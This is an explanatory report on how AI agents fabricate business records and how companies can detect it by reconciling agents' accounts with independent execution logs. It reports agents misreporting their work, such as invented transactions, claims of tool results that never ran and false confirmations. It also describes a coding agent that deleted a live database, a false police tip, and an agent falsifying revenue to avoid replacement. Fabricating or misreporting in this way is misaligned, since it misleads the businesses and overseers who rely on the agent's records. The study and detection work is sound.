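# Detecting fabricated records and invented interactions in business logs written by AI agents

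## Business records, AI agents and what counts as a fabricated entry

A business record is a company's note of something that happened, such as a sale, a payment, a delivery or a phone call with a customer. Companies keep most of these notes in databases, and they usually treat one database, called the system of record, as authoritative for each subject. The system of record is the general ledger for money and the customer file for dealings with customers. Managers, auditors and tax authorities rely on the entries without having seen the events they describe.

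AI agents now write some business records. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools over several steps. In SAP's *Financial Closing Assistant*, which helps companies close their books at the end of a period, agents post journal entries and accruals, and users decide how much of the work to give them. Microsoft documents an agent for its Business Central accounting software that reads customers' emails and turns them into quotes and orders. Sometimes an agent records something that never happened, and the false entry can look like a genuine one.

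### How an agent comes to write a record

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how that text leads to action. The business using the model gives it a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it takes. When a request arrives, such as an email from a customer, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to a program, for instance to look up the stock of a part. The software around the model, known as the runtime, performs the lookup and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

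The model can therefore describe a refund but needs a tool to pay it. It can write "I have issued the refund" whether or not the runtime made the payment.

Some runtimes make it easy for an agent to report the result of a tool call that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested thirteen older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In one set of runs with commercial models, 469 ended without executing a tool call. In 462 of those, the model had written its tool call and its final answer together. The runtime accepted the answer and stopped before executing the call, so the answer gave the result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, issued tool calls in 61% of runs under this runtime and in 93.5% under an interface built for tool calls.

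### One order, from email to ledger

Suppose a garage emails a parts wholesaler to order 40 brake discs at $35 each, and the wholesaler's agent handles everything up to the payment. The early steps resemble those of Microsoft's agent, which finds the customer by the sender's email address, checks stock, drafts a quote and converts it into an order once the customer confirms. In Microsoft's version, a person approves every message to the customer. The later steps follow *Selling Cycle Ledger Impact*, Frappe's guide to the accounting entries in its ERPNext software. Each ledger posting debits one account and credits another by the same amount. The wholesaler carries the discs in its books at $22 each, or $880 in total.

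According to the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), fabricated behaviour can arise at any stage of an agent's work. This order has at least seven points where that could happen.

| Step | Ledger posting | What can be untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the email | None | A delivery date or order number the garage never gave |
| Agent checks stock | None | A quantity written down although no lookup ran |
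| Sales order | None | A confirmation the garage never sent |
| Delivery note | Debit cost of goods sold $880, credit stock $880 | Goods that never left the warehouse |
| Invoice | Debit accounts receivable $1,400, credit sales $1,400 | A sale with no order or delivery behind it |
| Payment | Debit bank $1,400, credit accounts receivable $1,400 | Money that never arrived |
| Note in the customer file | None | A call or message that never took place |

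Accounting software works out the debits and credits, so an invented invoice balances just as a genuine one does. According to Microsoft, when a user posts a sales order in Business Central, the software updates the customer's account, the general ledger and the item ledger together. These entries will agree with one another even if the sale was invented, so their agreement is not evidence that the sale took place.

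### The agent's account and the execution log

This order ends up with two descriptions, the agent's account and the execution log. The agent's account is whatever the agent writes about what it did or found, including summaries, notes and log entries. The execution log is a record of tool calls and results captured by software the agent does not control. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), developers can capture calls with code built into the runtime or by intercepting them at the runtime's outer boundary.

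Whether a record is part of the agent's account depends on who wrote the description, not on the file's name. An "activity log" is part of that account if the agent fills it in. One screen can also mix the agent's account with other records. Business Central shows users a timeline of steps taken by the agent and by people, and Microsoft says it can also display the agent's reasoning, which is part of the agent's account wherever it appears.

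*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported searching the region Montreal, although its tool call named Ashburn. Nobody could have found this mismatch from the report alone. People who use agents seem to know that such failures can be hard to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, and the users thought the more severe kinds were also harder to notice.

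Even honest agents normally leave most of their logged actions out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs across 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. It is therefore more useful to check each claim in a report against the log entry that should support it than to flag every unreported action, which would raise constant false alarms.

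The log can show that an agent posted a ledger entry, but not that the entry is true. If the wholesaler's agent posts a payment that never arrived, the log will still contain a genuine tool call for the posting. An auditor can detect the fabrication because no earlier bank lookup in the log returned such a payment.

### Four kinds of fabricated record

A fabricated record is an entry in which the agent reports an event, value or action without any basis. Gurram uses a narrower definition, counting a run as fabricated if the agent states values or a successful change when no tool call ran, or claims a change that never succeeded. A fabricated entry can still be true, for example if the agent makes up a delivery date of March 2 and the garage happens to want the discs that day.

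An invented transaction is an entry in the books for a business event that did not occur. For example, an agent might post a $1,400 payment on a garage's overdue invoice when no bank data supports the payment.

An invented interaction is a fabricated record of a conversation, message, call or meeting. For example, the entry "Spoke to Dana at the garage, happy with Thursday" is an invented interaction if no such conversation took place. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), on vending machines that AI agents run as small businesses, describes an agent that said it had emailed a safety inspection report, although it had no such report and could not send email.

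An agent may also report an action it never performed. For example, it tells the garage it has changed the delivery address, but the order still shows the old one. Only the agent's account is wrong in this case, whereas an invented payment corrupts the system of record. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in simulated business software that rejected an agent's changes and notified it of the rejection. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained false claims about actions or records, typically that a rejected change had gone through.

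The last and least dramatic kind of fabricated entry is a plausible value that the agent enters in place of a missing one. For example, the garage gave no purchase order number, but the form requires one, so the agent makes one up in the usual format. *ESCROW* (2026) reports an agent that found no line for year-to-date net pay on a pay document and tried to derive the figure from other fields. The result might have been correct, but the check was for a figure printed on the document, and there was none. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on agents that operate web pages, describes an agent that handled missing information better. When it reached a required comment box for which the user had supplied no text, it asked the user what to write.

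### Errors, test data and fraud

Many wrong entries are not fabricated. If the garage orders 40 discs and the agent enters 400, the agent had a source but miscopied it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, since agents also go wrong through poor planning or unfamiliar software. Their category of hallucinated actions is somewhat broader than fabrication as defined here, because it includes information the agent misperceived as well as information it made up.

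Overstatement is a borderline case of fabrication. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified 339 claims that programming agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 235 of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often alongside genuine edits and passing tests. Only 13 misreported whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. The proportions may well differ in a ledger, but a company looking for invented events should expect to find a lot of exaggeration too.

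Labelled test data is a simpler case. Developers fill test systems with made-up customers and orders, and nobody mistakes these entries for records of real events as long as they stay labelled. If someone copies them into the live ledger without the label, they become false entries through human error.

When a human commits the fraud, the agent may faithfully record what it received, such as a forged invoice from a supplier. Sadon and colleagues tested a similar case by planting Slack messages which said that a solved support ticket had been reopened. Sixteen of the 19 models then reported the ticket as open. The answer was wrong but it had a source, so a check that only confirms a source exists will miss such an entry.

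### Why intent can stay open

A company usually cannot establish whether an agent meant to deceive. Andon Labs found deception hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. Its agents sometimes gave false information because the facts no longer fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, or because they had failed to look something up. In Gurram's runs, much of the cause was the runtime. An entry for a payment that never took place looks the same in the ledger whatever the cause, and the bookkeeper has to reverse it.

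Researchers who measure the problem mostly check agents' claims against records, without asking about motive. Yang and colleagues did this with work records, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared customer-service agents' closing claims with the final state of the database.

An agent's intent affects which evidence to trust. An agent that is hiding something may answer questions misleadingly and keep its own notes consistent with its story. In that case, a check that relies on the agent's cooperation is weak, and an execution log that the agent cannot edit is more reliable.

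### Recall, false positives and precision

A check can miss fabricated records and it can flag genuine ones, so one number will not describe it. Recall is the share of fabricated records that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine records that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are in fact fabricated, and it depends on the other two and on how common fabrication is:

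precision = (recall × fabricated records) ÷ (recall × fabricated records + false positive rate × genuine records)

The wholesaler's agent posts 10,000 ledger entries a month, counting each posting's debit and credit together as one entry, and records 2,000 customer contacts. Twenty of the ledger entries and 10 of the contacts are invented. A real company would not know those two figures in advance, but assuming them makes it possible to calculate how many invented records a check would catch and how many genuine ones it would wrongly flag. The check in this example has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

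| | Ledger entries | Customer contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Records per month | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Fabricated | 20 | 10 |
| Fabricated and flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Genuine but flagged | about 100 | about 20 |
| Precision | 15% | 31% |

The check is equally good in both columns, but its precision is lower for the ledger because fabrication is rarer there (1 in 500 entries, compared with 1 in 200 contacts).

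A detector can also have high precision but modest recall. Gurram's simple rule flagged a run if no tool had returned anything and the answer still stated a tool's result. A second language model, the model judge, decided which answers were fabricated. Against those decisions, the rule had a precision of 96% and a recall of 66%, meaning that nearly all the answers it flagged were fabricated but it missed about a third of the fabricated ones.

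A detector's published precision depends on how common fabrication was in its test sample, so it may not hold for other logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector for programming agents' reports that reached 91% precision and 87% recall, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful claims. Those rates imply that about one in five claims in their sample was unfaithful. If the detector kept the same recall and false positive rate on the wholesaler's ledger, which is far from certain, it would catch 17 of the 20 invented entries and flag about 224 genuine ones, for a precision of 7%. At five minutes an entry, checking the flagged entries would take about 20 hours a month, and three invented entries would still be missed.

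## When agents invent records: documented cases and experiments

Public cases show what agents have invented and how people found out, and experiments measure how often agents invent things and which conditions make it more likely.

### Invented customers and an invented witness

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent generated 4,000 users who did not exist, according to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), which drew on Lemkin's posts and a video. Lemkin said the agent made up data and reports to cover up bugs and lied about the results of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code works.

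Lemkin noticed the invented data himself. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates his complaint to July 17, the eighth day of the project, so the data was at most about a week old.

The agent also deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune, and told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep development and live databases apart. The remarks these outlets quote from Masad concern the deletion, so Lemkin is the only source for the 4,000 invented people. Lemkin also said the agent admitted to lying on purpose, but an agent's confession is weak evidence of what happened or why, because it is more text generated by the same agent.

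A year later, on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, entered an invented witness account in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the writer recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The agent asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

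The agent's task was to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Nobody had asked it to deceive the police. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis could change that view.

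A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days after the agent sent it, and told the police on October 7. Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* reports that the police looked for the tip only after Anthropic told them, and found it in the website's records. The false tip had been in their system for 81 days before they knew about it.

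Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of its cases so far as minimal. The police accepted that safeguards had limited the damage but called the delay unacceptable. There was also some luck, because the filter marked the tip as spam without anyone judging whether it was true. If the tip had got through, an investigator would have seen an anonymous message much like one from a real witness.

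### How incident catalogues choose their cases

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a longer list of 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It scores each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Twenty-five involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

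METR's catalogue includes only cases where agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It would normally exclude a case where an agent makes up a plausible order number to fill an empty field. It would also exclude the Philadelphia tip if Anthropic's reading of the transcript is right. METR also leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Eighteen incidents come from METR's evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. Of the public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. That share partly reflects how much Anthropic discloses. METR says companies may have missed or withheld more severe incidents.

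For these reasons, a business cannot use the catalogue to estimate how often its own agent will invent something, but the catalogue is more useful for showing which evidence survives. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is encouraging for companies that keep execution logs, although an agent that did erase its traces would be less likely to appear in a catalogue.

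### Fabrication after a tool fails

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University measured how often agents fabricate by deliberately making tools fail. They gave agents eight tools, including a file reader, a database and a local web server, and 30 tasks that required a minimum of two to seven tool calls each. Every task had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it if the first failed.

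The researchers then made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Retrying cleared timeouts, network errors and locked databases half the time, but never cleared the other six faults, such as a denied permission. Four agents each attempted every task three times under each fault that applied to that task. This produced 525 runs with a planned fault for each agent, or 2,100 in total.

Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the agents tested, compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

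| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. When it failed, it gave a false answer about half the time. A company that chose between the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference, which matters in bookkeeping because someone can follow up on "data unavailable" but may never notice a wrong figure.

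The kind of fault made an even larger difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data that looks like a success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program stops with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
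| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

When agents were denied permission, they almost never reached the correct answer, but they usually admitted it. Partial data was much more dangerous. The 38.3% figure for partial data may be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output was unchanged (for example, because there was only one row to return).

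The fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of agent explained 3.8%. Both shares are small, so the task and chance presumably mattered a lot too. The study used only 30 tasks, a simulated web service and a restricted set of commands, and some answers it counted as fabricated may have been ordinary mistakes.

These rates come from runs in which the researchers had planned a fault, so they are much higher than a business should expect across all its records. Suppose 50 of the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly ledger entries depend on a lookup that returned partial data. At a fabrication rate of 38.3%, about 19 of those entries would be false. The company could reduce that number by using a better model or by fixing the lookup.

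### A revenue total with half the rows missing

In one of the study's examples, an agent had to report total revenue from a table. The tool returned only half of the rows, without an error. The agent added up those rows and reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

The missing rows accounted for $16,750, or 34% of the revenue. A company that calculated an 8% sales tax from the agent's figure would pay $2,560 instead of $3,900.

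The agent added the numbers correctly, and they all came from the tool, but it had no basis for claiming that these were all the rows. A program that checks the total by adding up the same rows will also get $32,000 and accept the answer. Someone could catch the error by comparing the number of rows received with the number in the table, or the total with a separate sales figure.

### Silent ingestion

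For faults that retrying could not fix, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often each agent repeated the same visibly failing call. Their findings differed from the natural expectation that agents fabricate after several failed attempts, when they are running out of options.

| Retries of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
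| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Agents that kept retrying mostly ended with an honest failure, but this does not prove that retrying makes an agent honest. Partial data looks like a success, so the agent sees no failure to retry, and runs with that fault tend to land in the first row. When the fault was a denied permission or a missing login, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

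For partial and malformed data, the researchers therefore counted repeats of the affected call whether or not the call appeared to have failed. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of these runs ended in fabrication. The researchers call this silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid on arrival and bases its answer on that data. The other 55 runs involved more repeats but were too few to show whether repeating the call would have helped.

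A further experiment kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned, to test whether the content of the faulty result was responsible for the fabrication. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, in 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when they received a message that the data was unavailable. With that message instead of partial data, DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% to zero, but the small Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%.

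Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers made the agents act without written reasoning, while the share of correct answers stayed about the same. Telling the agents to report missing data and never make up a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall. This instruction reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% with denied permissions, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed. The study's Monitor, a second model that reviewed the agents' work, also helped least with partial data.

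Gurram saw a similar weakness when a tool returned accurate data about the wrong subject. After an agent wrote its first tool call, Gurram changed one detail before the call ran, for example replacing London with Manchester. In runs where every call ran without errors, agents got 186 of 277 tasks wrong that the same model had solved without interference. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call with the original detail.

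### Why an error message helps

If agents fabricate because they fail to notice a fault, a clear error message should make them more honest. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) with short questions about fictional internal systems, such as the balance of an account or the stock of a product. The agent could find the answer only by calling a tool, and the tool never returned a usable answer. The main analysis used 688 questions and one model, Google's gemini-2.5-flash.

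An answer was dishonest if the agent stated a value that it did not have, or refused with a false excuse, such as saying it was not allowed to look up balances. When the tool reported an error, none of the answers were dishonest. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, the result depended on what was in the response:

| What the tool returned while reporting success | Dishonest answers |
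|---|---|
| A placeholder marking the value as redacted | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | 23.3% |
| Outdated data | 18.6% |
| A response without the required field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response that broke off before the value | 3.5% |

The low figure for broken-off responses doesn't contradict the Carnegie Mellon result, because the faults were different. In this test, the response ended before the requested value, so the agent could see that it was missing. In the revenue example, the incomplete data was more dangerous because the agent received enough rows to calculate a believable total.

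The two studies also differ on clear errors. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after an error, while Kaynar and colleagues found a 15.3% fabrication rate after a denied permission. One likely reason is that the Carnegie Mellon agents had longer tasks and other places to look, which gave them more chances to piece together a wrong answer from other sources.

The 45.3% includes some answers that a bookkeeper would easily spot as wrong. Sethi and colleagues also counted an answer as fabricated if the agent reported the unusable text as the value, for example by giving a balance of "[REDACTED]". A human checked the labels on only 30 answers, and the model judge came from the same family as the main model.

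The researchers found that none of the standard prompts in nine frameworks for building agents told the model what to do when a tool fails. When they required the model to state whether the retrieval had worked before giving its answer, dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 to 6. Telling the model to verify the data, without giving it a way to declare failure, worked less well. Part of the problem seems to be that developers ask for an answer without telling the model that it may report a failure.

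### Results from tools that never ran

Agents also report tool results when no tool has run. Gurram measured this for thirteen models in runs with an altered first call, using 200 runs for most models and 50 for three. A simple rule flagged between 0% and 42.5% of runs as fabricated, depending on the model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 37% | 42.5% |
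| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 99% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 0% |

Models that often skipped the tool call generally fabricated more. GPT-4o-mini was one exception. It called a tool in only 40% of its runs but fabricated in 14.5%, because many of its answers without a tool call did not claim a result. These fabrication rates are minimums, because the rule misses many cases. By the model judge's count, Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated in 65.5% of its runs.

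Much of the fabrication came from the runtime, which accepted final answers before it had executed the tool call. The judge classified 272 of the commercial models' 469 runs without a tool call as fabricated. The runtime had accepted an answer too early in all but seven of the 469 runs, so it played a part in at least 265 (97%) of the 272 fabrications.

Gurram expects that much of the fabrication would disappear if the runtime stopped the model after each tool call, or rejected any final answer that followed a call the runtime had not executed. Both are changes to ordinary software and need no new model. They might not have prevented all 265 cases, because some models might have made up a result anyway.

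The tools in this experiment were simulated, and agents might behave differently with real ones. In a separate test, Gurram ran four OpenAI models on the same 80 tasks with both kinds. The models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A company choosing a model can miss the problem if it relies on crude scoring. Simple text matching passed 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers, partly because they mentioned the right city or event. Gurram's validator, which also checked the tool calls and values, passed 5.6% of the same runs.

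### Pressure and conflicting rules

In the cases above, the agents had faulty data or none. Agents can also invent things because their instructions leave them no honest way to respond. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes such a case, which researchers at J.P. Morgan noticed while testing a banking agent that ran on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the agent's connection would "die" unless it handed over information. The agent replied with a made-up software error message, and produced two more as the user kept asking. When the user offered a one-time password, the agent went back to work.

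The researchers then created the conflict on purpose. In the billing version of the test, the agent had to help a customer with a bill but could not open the billing page. A second model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. The researchers raised the pressure over nine levels, adding threats and hints and then blocking the honest responses one by one.

At the first four levels, the agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns of conversation. Instead, it revealed data it should have withheld (62 times) or dropped its role as a bank employee (26 times). After the researchers removed the billing data and made the agent stay in its role, it began to invent technical problems. It told one customer that a hand-off between the customer record system and the "billing module" was taking longer than expected, although its instructions mentioned no billing module.

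The researchers also ran eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, four at this level and four at a higher one. Invented obstacles appeared in 14 of 240 turns at the lower level and 71 of 240 at the higher one, but two of the eight sessions had none under the same conditions.

In a final test, the researchers gave the agent the correct account balance at either turn 5 or turn 15 of a conversation. The agent used the balance at turn 5, before it had invented anything, but at turn 15, after several inventions, it ignored the balance and continued with its story. This suggests that an agent's earlier false statements can keep it from correcting itself, but the researchers ran each condition only once.

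The evidence for spontaneous invention is weaker than the session counts suggest. All of it comes from GPT-4o. The pressure levels are cumulative, and the early ones permit the agent to offer plausible explanations and hint at how to do so. The next-to-last level supplies examples and forbids the agent to retract anything. The count also depends on how fabrication is defined. The researchers recorded none at the fifth level, although the agent cited "audit restrictions" that did not exist.

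This situation is fairly common in business. Suppose the wholesaler tells its agent to always give customers a reason for a delay and never mention internal rules. A garage asks about an order that the agent is not allowed to open. The agent writes "warehouse system down, will call back Monday" and saves the same note in the customer file. The note is a fabricated record, and the warehouse's system log would contradict it. According to Anderson, Anthropic describes a related tendency in Claude, which sometimes works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given and should stop.

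Threats to replace an agent may also lead it to falsify accounts. In an informal experiment from 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet prepared financial reports for a fictional company and read that a newer system would replace it if revenue turned negative. It falsified data in 40% of test cases, for example by reporting losses as positive revenue. The write-up doesn't include the number of cases, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

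An ordinary profit target can have a similar effect without any threat. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes simulations in which Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung had 20 AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Each started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Some agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and some refused refunds by claiming that a defect was normal product variation.

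The agents also paid for the text they generated, so thinking about a complaint cost them money. Their reasoning logs show that they first decided refunds carefully, then began rejecting most requests, often without review. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate. The logs are more direct evidence of that than a wrong answer alone would be, although the agents wrote the logs too. Harvard's account gives examples but no rates, so it does not show how common invented policies were.

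An invented policy is easier to check than many other false records, because the company knows its own rules. If the wholesaler's agent rejects a return under a "14-day brake parts policy", a manager can look for that policy in the company's terms. It is harder to notice that the refusal needs checking, since the customer may accept it without complaint.

### Whether the rates hold for newer models

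Many of the models in these experiments are now old. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Gurram's models mostly from 2023 to 2025. Sethi and colleagues relied mainly on gemini-2.5-flash, from 2025. The most recent models with measured rates are Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, in the Carnegie Mellon study. None of these three studies measured the strongest models of late 2026.

Newer models still mislead their users. METR's catalogue includes 13 incidents with Claude Mythos Preview and seven with Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026. Because METR selected the incidents, they do not show whether the problem has become more or less common.

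A more capable model does not necessarily fabricate less. The larger Llama model fabricated less than the smaller one, but GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, fabricated in 0.5% of Gurram's runs, compared with 11.0% for the larger GPT-4.1-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 had widely different fabrication rates despite similar accuracy.

A company can measure how often its own agent fabricates records by repeating the Carnegie Mellon approach in a test copy of its systems. For example, it could cut a sales export in half and see whether the agent reports the gap. A few runs without fabrication would not show that the rate is low. GPT-4o fabricated in none of its 50 runs in Gurram's experiment, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits such a result, reached 7.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which fabricated in none of 200 runs, it reached 1.9%. If every entry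 carried the same risk, a rate of 1.9% would mean about 190 false entries a month in a log that gains 10,000.

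## Comparing the agent's account with an independent log of its actions

An execution log can show whether a reported action took place, because only a real tool call leaves an entry in it. Gurram's rule checked only whether any tool had returned anything. A fuller comparison checks each action in the agent's account, including its inputs, against the log.

### Recording what the agent does

Vispute and Kadam, engineers at Oracle, describe a design in which three programs, called interceptors, copy the agent's activity into a log as it happens.

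The first interceptor records tool calls. Many tools run as separate programs that exchange messages with the runtime under a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The engineers wrap each of these programs in another one that logs every message and passes it along unchanged, so the agent cannot tell the wrapped tool from the original.

The second logs each shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), with its arguments and the time, before the command runs. The third watches the agent's working folders and logs every file the agent creates, changes or deletes.

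A log of file changes is more reliable than inspecting the folder afterwards. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests with a planted file that programs could load in place of a genuine one. One agent deleted the trace the planted file left when it ran, but an independent log had recorded the run. Another agent reported that the file had never run, although the log recorded 19 executions.

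In the Oracle design, the agent can read all three logs but cannot change them. The logs still have gaps. If the agent starts a script that sends a web request, the shell log will contain the command but not the request. A log also needs enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Such a log shows that the agent used the database, but nobody can use it to check what the agent asked or found.

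### A five-step session

After each session, a program called the reconciler compares the logs with the agent's list of its steps. This list, unlike an ordinary report, must include every step, so a logged call that is missing from it counts as a discrepancy.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent lists five steps for the garage's order. The log also contains five calls, but they are not the same five.

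| Agent's account | Execution log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the garage by its email address | Customer lookup with that address | Match |
| Checked the stock of front brake discs | Stock lookup for rear brake discs | Altered input |
| Checked the garage's credit limit | No call | Invented action |
| Created an order for 40 discs | Order created for 40 discs | Match |
| Emailed the garage a confirmation | Email sent to the garage | Match |
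| Nothing | Garage's discount changed from 5% to 15% | Hidden action |

Four of the five reported steps (80%) match a logged call, and one is invented. Four of the five logged calls (80%) appear in the agent's account, and one is hidden. The agent named the right tool in all four matching pairs, but the inputs agree in only three (75%).

The reconciler combines such results into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam list its parts as the coverage of tool calls and shell commands, the share of matching tool names, and the rates of invented and hidden actions. They do not give a formula, and the score depends on which one is used. The session involves six different actions, and the two records agree completely on three, which would give a score of 0.50. If inputs are ignored, they agree on four, which would give 0.67. The reconciler compares inputs, but the list includes no rate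 for them, so it is unclear whether the rear-disc lookup would lower the score at all.

A high score can also hide a serious problem. If the unreported discount change were the only discrepancy among 200 actions, the score would be 0.995. A company is safer reviewing each discrepancy, starting with those that affected money or customer terms.

Vispute and Kadam tried the design in a preliminary deployment with an agent that investigates software failures. Their paper includes a plan for evaluating the design but no detection rates.

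### When a missing entry proves an invention

When an agent reports a credit check that isn't in the log, the absence proves the agent invented the check only if the log would have recorded a real one. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with a made-up company whose agent emails documents to outsiders. A person must approve each email that has an attachment, and a separate server logs the approvals.

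For one email, the server's log is complete and contains no approval, which proves that the agent broke the rule. For another, the company lost an hour of the log while moving its storage, so the email may have been approved even though no surviving record shows it. Zhao calls this case undecidable. Similarly, the wholesaler needs to know that its interceptors were running for the whole session before it accuses the agent of inventing the credit check.

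### How well the comparison works

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many false entries such a comparison finds. They ran five runtimes for programming agents on 14 tasks and kept a second log outside each runtime. One part of this log recorded the messages between the runtime and the model, and the other recorded the programs started and the files changed.

The researchers then altered copies of the runtimes' own records by adding, changing or removing one item in each. They compared every record with the outside log to find invented or changed items, which appeared only in the record, and missing items, which appeared only in the log.

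In the strictest test, the researchers set all the rules before the runs began and used a model from a company whose models they had not used in the earlier runs.

| Alteration | Found |
|---|---|
| Invented item | 19 of 19 |
| Changed item | 16 of 17 |
| Removed item | 29 of 30 |

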